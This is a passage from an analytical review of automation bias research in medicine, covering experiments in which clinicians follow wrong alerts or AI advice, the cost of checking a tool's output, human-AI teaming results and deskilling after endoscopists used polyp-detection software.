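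Skitka calls this an action bias, but some of it seems reasonable. Suppose a source that is 80% reliable indicates that the reactor is overheating, one that is 90% reliable indicates that it isn't, and overheating had a 50% chance beforehand. If the sources err independently, the odds of overheating are (0.8/0.2) to (0.9/0.1), or 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. A 31% chance of a radiation leak could justify cutting off the electricity for a few hours. The students' choices were roughly consistent with this reasoning, since they favoured a shutdown more strongly when overheating could release radiation, and in the car study they favoured stopping only when the neighbourhood was safe.

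This makes the flight experiment harder to interpret, because every instruction from the aid was to take some action. Students may have made some of their commission errors because they were inclined to act when in doubt, whatever the source of the instruction.

Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look for other information, and that they don't discount that information once they have it. The scenario studies are evidence against a general tendency to discount gauges. But participants read each source's reliability as a percentage and had nothing else to do, which made it easy to compare the sources sensibly. A doctor has to judge an alert's reliability for herself, usually while other patients are waiting. The studies also can't distinguish a person who never looks from one who looks without taking anything in, because the written scenarios made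 both failures unlikely.

### Opening the reference and still making the mistake

A prescribing experiment that logged what people opened gives more direct evidence. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed how 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training checked prescriptions for fictional patients. One of the drugs requested in each case was unsafe for the patient, and students could identify it by opening a drug reference in the software. The researchers told them that alerts could be wrong and that the reference should settle any disagreement.

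Every student worked on some cases without alerts, some with correct alerts and some with incorrect ones. In the cases with incorrect alerts, the software failed to warn about the unsafe drug and falsely warned about a safe one. Fewer students opened the reference for the unsafe drug in these cases than in those without alerts. Students who used the reference spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 27% with incorrect alerts and 18% with correct ones. When the software was giving alerts, the lack of one for the unsafe drug evidently made some students less likely to look it up.

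Failing to check explains only some of the errors, though. When the alerts were incorrect, 46% of the students who opened the reference for the unsafe drug still missed the problem. The researchers connect this to "looking but not seeing", in which people look at information but don't process it well enough to notice what it means.

Without alerts, 35% of the students who opened the right reference also missed the problem, so most of these failures were probably unrelated to the software. Some students may have failed to connect a sentence about a drug with a line in the patient's history. The 11-point difference could be an effect of the alerts, but it is an imperfect estimate because students chose whether to open the reference, and those who opened it with alerts may have differed from those who opened it without them.

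False warnings led to a similar result. Of the students who opened a reference that contradicted the warning, 46% still left out the safe drug. Some may have missed the contradiction, while others may have understood it and preferred to be cautious. The researchers logged what students opened and for how long, but not what they understood, so the log can't distinguish between these explanations.

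Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, recorded the eye movements of 19 hospital residents as they diagnosed written cases. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. Residents who corrected a wrong suggestion spent 6.3 seconds on the facts that pointed to the right diagnosis. Those who failed to correct it spent 3.9 seconds on them, about as long as residents who had received a correct suggestion.

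So the residents who went wrong had not skipped the contradicting facts. The extra 2.4 seconds the others spent reading may have helped them see the conflict, or they may have seen it first and then reread the facts. The estimate is imprecise because residents corrected a wrong suggestion in only 22 of the recorded cases. The researchers presented the suggestions as a colleague's, so the result doesn't show that a computer's suggestions would have the same effect.

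### Attention and the aid's good record

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both result from how people distribute their attention. Their explanation covers both failing to look at information and looking at it without taking it in.

People who work with a reliable aid become inclined to watch it less. The strength of this inclination depends on the aid, their experience and their attitude to automation. Whether they act on it depends on the situation, especially on how many other tasks need their attention. If they do, they may look at the raw information less often, or think about it too little to notice that it conflicts with the aid's advice. Because the aid is usually right, they save effort and usually see no harm, which strengthens the inclination until they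 notice the aid fail.

This explains how someone can miss an aid's errors without having formed a belief that it is accurate, as the students in Skitka's experiment did. It also fits older experiments by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, who found in 1993 that people often missed an automated system's failures when they had other tasks to do at the same time, but detected them well when monitoring the system was their only task.

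The aided students in Skitka's study didn't follow the target significantly better than the unaided students, though we might expect them to have done so if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. They also reported working just as hard. Perhaps the extra attention was too small to affect their tracking, or perhaps they paid less attention overall.

People also accept an aid's errors when they have only one thing to do. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from healthcare and other fields and found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones in which the advice was hard to check. Few of the studies tested statistically whether people with the aid made more errors than people without it, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

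### How hard the advice is to check

Participants in Skitka's experiment could check an instruction with one look at a gauge. Checking a drug warning means finding the right page of a reference, reading it and comparing it with the patient's other conditions. To check a suggested diagnosis, a doctor may have to work through the whole case herself, which she hoped the tool would spare her. Lyell and Coiera argue that the mental load of such checks contributes to automation bias, and that efforts to prevent the bias might therefore focus on reducing the load.

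The prescribing experiment gives this idea only mixed support. Some cases required three prescriptions, while others required eight and included more patient details. Students spent 20% of their time on the references in the longer cases, compared with 34% in the shorter ones, but they were no less likely to open the reference that mattered. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the first paper on the experiment, reports that neither the longer cases nor interruptions increased automation bias errors. One reason may be that the longer cases mainly required more checks, with each check only somewhat harder.

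The students who missed the unsafe drug experienced a lower mental load than those who caught it. This suggests they were putting in less effort, so overload isn't an obvious explanation for their errors either.

Advice from a language model can be especially laborious to check because one paragraph may contain several separate claims. Sánchez thinks fluent, confident wording may also make people more likely to accept it, but found no study that tested this directly.

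### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything would defeat the purpose of having an aid. A check is worth making when

(chance of error) × (chance that a check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs 1,000 minutes of extra work. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16 minutes on average, so it is worth making. If the tool is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a check saves only 4 minutes and costs more than it is worth. The break-even error rate is 10 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 1.25%. (Measuring the loss in working time leaves out the harm to the patient. If a missed error cost the equivalent of 10,000 minutes, checking would pay even at an error rate of 0.5%.)

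Difficult checks are less worthwhile because they take longer and find fewer errors. If a check takes 20 minutes and finds only 40% of errors, the break-even error rate rises from 1.25% to 5%. A sensible person would then stop checking a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases, even if they trusted it no more than before.

The calculation should use the error rate for the type of case at hand. Suppose the tool makes 5 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and half of them occur among the 50 patients with kidney disease. Checking all 1,000 recommendations would take 10,000 minutes and save about 4,000. Checking only those 50 patients' recommendations would take 500 minutes and save 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 minutes per patient, or 2,000 in all. A clinician who knows where a tool tends to fail can therefore do better by checking only those cases than by checking every case or none.

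An alert and the absence of an alert can also have very different error rates. Suppose one patient in 20 has sepsis, and a model catches 80% of cases but is right in only one alert in five, roughly as COMPOSER was in earlier work. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 200, of whom 160 don't have sepsis. Of the 800 not flagged, 10 would have sepsis. An alert would be wrong 80% of the time, and the absence of one only 1.25% of the time. A nurse might understandably find the absence of an alert reassuring, but a missed case of sepsis can kill, so the low error rate doesn't justify skipping a quick look at the patient.

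In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki drew a similar conclusion about research on complacency. Someone who checks an aid as often as she should will still miss some of its failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove that she was complacent. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often she should have checked and then show that she checked less often.

Skitka's experiment suggests that students with an automated aid checked the instruments too little for the task they were given, although she did not calculate this herself. About 6% of the aid's announcements gave a wrong instruction, and a student could detect the mistake with one look at an instrument that was always right. Events the aid failed to announce were harder to catch, because students had to keep watching the instruments throughout the flight. But the unaided students did this, and their tracking was not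 significantly worse. If the aided students had handled the 12 events that the aid got wrong or missed as well as unaided students would have, and kept their results on the other 88, they would have responded correctly to about 95 events instead of 88.67. Saving effort may still have been reasonable from their point of view, because they were taking part for course credit and apparently faced no penalty for mistakes.

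Clinicians can face a similar conflict, because the person who spends 10 minutes on a check usually isn't the one who suffers if she skips it. A decision that makes sense for a busy doctor may be a bad one for her patient. Some experiments have tested whether people check more when they expect to justify their decisions. If checking takes time away from a sicker patient, though, more is lost than 10 minutes of work.

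Even a clinician who wants to check at the right rate has trouble working out what that rate is. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, which made checking worthwhile in the first example, she has a 36% chance of seeing no errors in 50 uses. She might reasonably conclude that it hardly ever fails. If she then stops checking, she loses her main way of finding out that she was wrong, or that the tool has become less accurate since a software update. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile even when the calculation for a single case doesn't justify them.

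## What wrong advice does to clinicians' decisions

A clinician who doesn't check a tool's advice will sometimes make a mistake by following it. To measure how often this happens, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers, make some of the advice wrong and count the correct decisions. Clinicians generally do worse with wrong advice than with right advice. Several of the best-known experiments never measured how the clinicians would have done alone, which makes it harder to tell how much of the difference comes from wrong advice making decisions worse and how much from right advice making them better.

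### A trial with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. They reported it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and later in NEJM AI. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered writing prompts and critically evaluating the output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half the physicians had error-free recommendations, and the other half had recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

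Three other physicians, who didn't know which advice each participant had seen, scored the participants' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. Participants given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

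These averages cover all six cases, but the two groups received different advice on only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the cases with planted errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the other participants, the gap on those cases among physicians who consulted it was around 40 points.

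Everyone had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians still follow wrong advice, but not whether the training helped. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians with similar training.)

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, and this limits what the 28 points can mean. The gap between right and wrong advice has two parts:

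accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice = (right advice − alone) + (alone − wrong advice)

Suppose physicians would score 85% on the three cases with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. If they would score 75% without advice, wrong advice lowers their score by 18 points and right advice raises it by 10. If they would score only 60% without advice, wrong advice lowers their score by 3 points and right advice raises it by 25. Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong advice degrades physicians' performance, but they showed only that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice.

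*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) has the same gap in its design. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to choose a category for how suspicious each mammogram looked, and showed them a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of the experiment. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose correctly 82% and 46% of the time.

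This experiment had no unaided baseline either, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Still, it is hard to believe that trained radiologists working alone would choose the right category only one time in five, unless the 12 mammograms were unusually difficult. The wrong advice must have caused some of the 60-point drop, but how much is unknown. Sánchez, whose review covers both experiments, treats such findings as signals from single or limited studies that don't establish the size of the harm.

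### The same advice from a colleague

In all these studies the wrong advice came from a machine, or seemed to, so they don't show whether the same advice from a colleague would have done as much harm. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short description and a piece of advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the doctors were told it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

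Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among the radiologists and 38 among the other doctors. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much. A hospital that surveyed its radiologists' opinions of a tool could therefore get a misleading idea of how they would use it.

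The result suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias would happen with any adviser. A doctor who sees a diagnosis before she has formed her own may start looking for signs that fit it, whoever proposed it. Residents in the eye-tracking study by Staal and colleagues often failed to correct wrong suggestions that supposedly came from a colleague. An experiment with wrong machine advice and no human advice for comparison can show that advice misled people, but it can't show that they deferred because it came from a machine. (A non-significant difference is not proof of no difference, of course, and the label could still have had a modest effect that this study missed.)

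Another reason machines may do more harm in practice is the timing of their advice. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves. A tool can give them an answer before that, for every patient. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake with every doctor who uses it.

With only two wrong-advice cases per doctor, the experiment can't really identify which doctors are especially easy to mislead. Among the non-radiologists, 42% got both cases wrong, and the researchers call these doctors susceptible. Another 17% got both right. Chance would produce a similar pattern even if all the doctors were alike. On average, the non-radiologists got about 62.5% of these cases wrong, and if each of them had that same chance of error, about 39% (0.625 × 0.625) would get both wrong. The figures for radiologists, 28% wrong on both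 and 28% right on both, are also only slightly above what chance would give. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible.

### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 13 family doctors from Madrid's health service held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, each played by a language model. In every consultation, a separate program listened and produced a running list of possible diagnoses. The researchers randomly selected 140 consultations in which the doctor saw the list, and hid it in the other 120. Comparing the two groups helps separate the program's influence on the doctors from coincidental agreement.

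When the program was wrong and doctors could see its suggestions, their first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestions were hidden, doctors made the same mistake on their own in 19 of 47 (40%). Without this comparison, a researcher might have blamed the program for all 29 errors, when doctors would probably have made about 20 of them anyway.

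The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37. This is compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal of it.

The program helped overall. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's final three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without, after adjustment, a gain of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). The gain seemed to come from difficult cases. It was 44 points in the hardest quarter, but doctors did 8 points worse with the program in the easiest quarter, where those who already knew the answer had little to gain from a suggestion and could be misled by it.

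These subgroup figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers ranked the cases by how well the unaided doctors had done on them. If unaided doctors did badly on a case by bad luck, it counted as hard, which made the aided doctors look better by comparison. The reverse happened with easy cases. Doctors in both conditions also had to work without reference sources, which favours the program, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

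### Adapting advice to make it better

Treatment decisions, unlike most diagnoses, can be nearly right. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied one such decision: how much fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give a patient with sepsis. They first checked their AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations looked better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but not in some kinds of complicated case, such as patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems.

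They then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complicated written cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician saw AI advice for all but one case. One group's advice was a single recommended treatment, and it was poor. Always following it would have meant choosing the best available treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. This group chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

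Bad advice did no visible damage to this group. To find out why, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and blood pressure drugs on the other, and counted how often physicians chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one. For example, a physician who saw a recommendation for a lot of fluid and no drugs might have given somewhat less fluid. Sivaraman and colleagues call this behaviour advice adaptation. When the recommendation was poor, physicians with advice chose a neighbouring treatment 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. When it was good, they did so 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians.

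The physician in the example rejected the recommendation, but it may well have shaped her decision. The usual scoring, which records only whether a person follows or rejects advice, would not capture any such influence. A few participants wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, and most of them were in the group with a single recommendation.

A less flattering possible explanation is that physicians simply split the difference between their own plan and the tool's, which often leads to a treatment next to the recommended one. This helped in these cases because, when the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be the best ones than treatments further away. The same habit would do harm if a recommendation were badly wrong. Some physicians also followed poor advice exactly. Physicians with a recommendation chose exactly the recommended treatment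 in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

Another group saw a list of treatments to avoid. When the tool wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians chose them 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice. A warning is harder to adapt than a recommendation because it includes no proposed treatment for a physician to improve.

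### Whether experience protects clinicians

Two further studies compared beginners with qualified staff. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to judge whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. They did this first without AI help, then with a coloured map of the areas that had influenced an AI, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no result and its confidence level. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

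In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 doctors and medical trainees to decide whether children should be evaluated for autism. Each participant read four real case histories, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a conclusion.

| Study | What the figures show | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
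| Dratsch and colleagues | Accuracy with right advice, then with wrong advice | 80%, then 20% | 82%, then 46% |
| Gaube and colleagues | Accuracy with right advice, then with wrong advice | about 75%, then 38% | about 90%, then 50% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Change from unaided accuracy when the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |
| Leroy and colleagues | Correct decisions when the software was wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

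In all four studies, the more experienced group did better when the advice was wrong, but the reason may differ between studies. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment were also about 15 points better than the other doctors when the advice was right, so wrong advice lowered both groups' performance by about the same amount. The radiologists were better at reading chest X-rays in general. In the mammography study, experienced and inexperienced readers did equally well with right advice and differed only when it was wrong, which looks more like experience protecting them from wrong advice. Even so, the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

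The autism study adds almost nothing to this. The trainees' 0% accuracy with wrong advice rests on only four decisions, and the true rate could be as high as 60%. One of the two cases with wrong advice was also flawed, because the researchers had failed to delete a sentence from the notes saying that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and four of the six participants who saw its suggestion for this child got the answer wrong, compared with three of the six who read the same notes without it.

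Experience could be harmful if it makes people dismiss good advice as well as bad. The trained clinicians in the autism study were right less often than trainees when the software was right (56% against 69%), but the difference was only two decisions out of 16. In the X-ray study, qualified staff gained at least as much from correct verdicts as students did (14.7 points against 13.0), though they reported changing their minds less often (after 19% of verdicts, against 33% for students). They seem to have been more selective about advice while still benefiting from it when it was right.

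### How often a tool can be wrong and still help

The X-ray study recorded what people thought before they saw the AI's verdict, so it allows an estimate of something that the experiments without a baseline can't provide: how often a tool can be wrong before people would be better off without it. Call the rise in accuracy when the tool is right the gain, and the fall when it is wrong the harm. If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the average change in accuracy is

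(1 − e) × gain − e × harm

This is zero when

e = gain / (gain + harm)

Across all participants in the study by Rainey and colleagues, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. With effects of that size, the AI would lower average accuracy only if it were wrong in more than about 74% of cases (13.4 / (13.4 + 4.8)). Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6, which puts their threshold at about 58%.

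These error rates are surprisingly high. A tool that got 74% of yes-or-no questions wrong would be much worse than tossing a coin, and people would presumably notice and stop following its advice. The formula assumes that gain and harm stay the same as the error rate changes, which is reasonable only for error rates near the study's 43%. Participants' trust in the AI had already fallen by 0.7 points on a five-point scale after three examinations.

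The harm is also a shaky number. The fall of 4.8 points was not among the study's statistically significant results, so the true harm could be zero or much larger. (The published counts don't quite add up, either. They give 52 correct final decisions after wrong verdicts for the whole group, but 26 for students and 22 for qualified staff, which makes 48.)

The baseline may also be too low, because the researchers calculated unaided accuracy from judgements of single images, while participants gave their final answers after seeing every image in the examination. A break hidden from one angle may be visible from another, so seeing all the images could have helped even without the AI. If seeing them all raised accuracy by 5 points, the AI's real gain was 8.4 points, its real harm was 9.8 points, and the break-even rate was 46%, not 74%.

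The Madrid consultations give a second, rougher estimate of the break-even error rate. When the program was right, doctors' first diagnosis was correct in 73 of 89 consultations with its suggestions visible and 47 of 73 with them hidden, a gain of about 18 points. Subtracting these counts from the published totals of correct first diagnoses shows that when the program was wrong, doctors were correct in 6 of 51 consultations with its suggestions visible and 14 of 47 with them hidden, a harm of about 18 points. The gain and harm would therefore cancel out at an error rate of about 50%. The program was wrong in 38% of consultations, so by this estimate showing its suggestions still helped overall, but the estimate depends on very few cases.

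All these calculations treat a correct decision gained and a correct decision lost as equally important. If each harmful change costs patients *k* times as much as a helpful change benefits them, the break-even rate becomes gain / (gain + k × harm). With the figures from the X-ray study it falls quickly:

| Cost of a harmful change relative to a helpful one | All participants | Students | Qualified staff |
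|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 74% | 58% | 77% |
| 5 times | 36% | 21% | 41% |
| 10 times | 22% | 12% | 25% |

With the AI's help, the students' accuracy rose by 10.1 points on normal examinations and fell by 3.4 points on abnormal ones, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more injuries. Nine of the 21 examinations were abnormal, which means the two effects cancel out if a missed injury is about four times as bad as a false alarm. Many clinicians might consider it worse than that, because a false alarm may mean another scan or an unnecessary splint, while a missed fracture can heal badly. In that case, the AI's help would leave patients worse off overall even though it raised the students' average accuracy.

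### Applying these results to hospitals

The 14-point loss in the trial by Qazi and colleagues is not a forecast for a hospital, because the researchers made half of that group's advice wrong. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score on that case by about 28 points, as estimated earlier, a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases would lower the average score by 1.4 points compared with a perfect tool. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of suggestions wrong, and Gaube and colleagues 25%. Researchers use such high error rates because they would otherwise need a huge number of cases to see any errors.

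Each error might do more damage in practice, though. Study participants who see several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, while a clinician whose tool has been right for weeks has less reason to look closely. Studies that plant frequent errors therefore tend to exaggerate the total harm and may understate the harm per error.

Results also depend on which errors the researchers choose. A planted error can be too obvious or too subtle, or fall on a case that any doctor would get right alone. Real errors may fall on hard cases, where the doctor would often have been wrong too, as in the Madrid study. Wrong suggestions do less damage in such cases because doctors have less accuracy to lose, but doctors are also less likely to catch them.

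Participants in online experiments and studies using written cases can't harm a patient, so they may be less careful than they would be at work. In the X-ray study, 43% used a mobile phone. But participants also have no queue of patients waiting and no emergencies to interrupt them. The experiments mostly score a doctor's first answer, while a doctor on a ward can also order a test, examine the patient again or wait to see what happens, any of which might expose a wrong diagnosis before it does harm.

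Large trials in real screening programmes avoid some of these problems because the errors are the software's own and occur at their normal rate. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two radiologists in about 106,000 women. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0, both with a specificity of 98.5%. The AI's correct suggestions more than made up for any harm from its wrong ones. The trial can't show how often radiologists dropped a correct suspicion because of the AI, so a hospital that wanted to reduce such errors would still need the smaller experiments.

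### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A clinician using an AI tool can do better than one working without it and still do worse than the tool alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the summary in Qian's *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the combination outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. The combination did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one finished with the case before the other started.

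Research outside medicine has found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments from many fields and found that human-AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to help when the humans alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the same research and attributes the poor average result partly to experiments that paid too little attention to how people learn.

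The medical experiments fit Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern reasonably well. The sepsis physicians did better than their tool (47.1% against 31.8%) and reached 56.3% with its advice, though the improvement on their unaided results was uncertain. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the GPT-4 trial described earlier, found that the model alone outperformed unaided physicians and scored well above physicians who could use it. The X-ray study falls in between. Participants were right 52% of the time alone and 61% with the AI, which was right 57% of the time, but the problem with the baseline and the small margin make this weak evidence that people and AI do better together than either does alone.

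One reason for the pattern is that a person with a weaker partner can improve the result by taking the occasional good idea from it. With a much stronger partner, she has to recognize the few cases in which it is wrong and accept its advice in the rest, and the experiments on wrong advice show that most clinicians do this poorly. Combining opinions by a fixed rule avoids the problem. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports gains from pooling the diagnoses of people and AI models, because they tend to make different mistakes.

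In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone in studies that compared the two, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most studies reported benefits from pairing clinicians with AI, but that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom tracked patient outcomes.

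## What changes when clinicians use a tool for months

Most experiments on wrong advice last an hour or two, so they show how clinicians respond to a tool they have just started using. A clinician who uses the same tool every day learns roughly how often it is right, which should help her decide when to follow it. But after hundreds of correct outputs, she may check less carefully. And if the tool does part of the task for her, she may get out of practice at doing that part herself. A single session can therefore overstate or understate how well a tool will work after six months.

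### Four effects and a trial to measure them

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial of repeated use should estimate. Suppose doctors who have never used a tool are right in 70% of cases, and doctors using it for the first time are right in 78%. Doctors who have used it for months are right in 75% of cases with it and 66% without it.

| Effect | Groups compared | In the example |
|---|---|---|
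| Immediate | First use and no use | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation | Months of use and first use | 75 − 78 = −3 |
| Global | Months of use and no use | 75 − 70 = +5 |
| Skilling | Tool withdrawn after months of use and no use | 66 − 70 = −4 |

A hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool needs to know the global effect, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-hour experiment measures only the immediate effect. The skilling effect matters when the software is down or when a doctor moves to a hospital without it. All the groups have to work during the same period; otherwise, a change in the patients or in the doctors' general experience could look like an effect of the tool.

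A benefit that shrinks with use, as in the example, could mean that doctors have started to follow the tool blindly or to ignore it. Readers can't tell which from the four numbers, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the doctors as well. Counting how often doctors follow wrong advice and reject right advice would probably be more reliable than interviews.

Many trials randomly switch the tool on for some patients and off for others, with the same doctors treating both groups. If the doctors in the example were already used to the tool, such a trial would compare 75% with 66% and show a gain of 9 points, even though the gain over never having had the tool is only 5 points.

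This design can also understate how habits grow. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, a doctor becomes more likely to agree with the advice she sees as the running average of her past exposure to the tool rises. If seeing the advice for every patient would eventually make her 20 percentage points more likely to agree, a trial that shows it for half her patients would make her only about 10 points more likely.

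Their alternative is a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns each clinician to a schedule. Some have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest either receive it or lose it at different dates. At each date after the first, the researchers can compare people who have just received the tool, just lost it, always had it and never had it.

However, such a trial needs many clinicians. Five dates require ten schedules, so the 20 clinicians in the paper's illustration average two per schedule, and the estimated skilling effect at any date depends on the few who lost the tool on that date. The method also assumes that clinicians don't influence one another and that the tool stays the same. Both assumptions are risky in a hospital, where colleagues talk about the software and the supplier updates it.

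### How trust changes after bad advice

Two experiments have followed people's use of advice over repeated predictions. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, asked 401 people to make financial predictions over 18 days, with advice from either a human or an algorithm. When the advice was inaccurate, people used the algorithm's less than the human's throughout. The penalty for the inaccurate algorithm followed a logarithmic curve, changing quickly in the first days and more slowly later. The researchers conclude that first impressions are crucial.

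Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, tested what happens when an adviser makes one bad mistake and then does well. They analysed the choices of 87 people in Britain who played managers of a flood protection organization and forecast a river's water level over ten rounds. In each round, participants made a forecast, saw the adviser's forecast, revised their own and learned the true level. The adviser was labelled an "algorithm" for one group and an "expert" for the other, but both groups received the same advice, which was badly wrong in the first round and good in the other nine.

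Right after the mistake, people's use of the algorithm's advice did not fall significantly more than their use of the expert's. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight they gave to advice rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert. That is a big difference compared with the average weight of 0.36, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.57. With a further adjustment for what participants had expected of their adviser, the difference was 0.32 and just statistically significant. The result right after the mistake is no more certain, since the data are compatible with the weight falling by about 0.26 more for the algorithm than for the expert.

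The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Chacon and colleagues compared accurate and inaccurate advisers, while the adviser in the flood experiment was inaccurate only once. People may hold repeated errors against an algorithm more than against a person, but forgive it sooner if the errors stop. The flood experiment also made forgiveness easy. Participants saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave them reason to treat the first mistake as an exception, and they learned the true answer every time. By contrast, a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a mark on a mammogram may not find out until the patient's next screening, or may never find out.

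### Colonoscopy without the software

Months of use could also affect how well clinicians work without the tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the software was automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed them all, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

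The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days when the software was on, the rate was 25.3%.

The software appears to raise detection by 2.9 points when we compare days with and without it, but detection with the software was still 3.1 points lower than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have overstated the software's benefit in the same way, because doctors in the unaided group had become worse at detection from using it.

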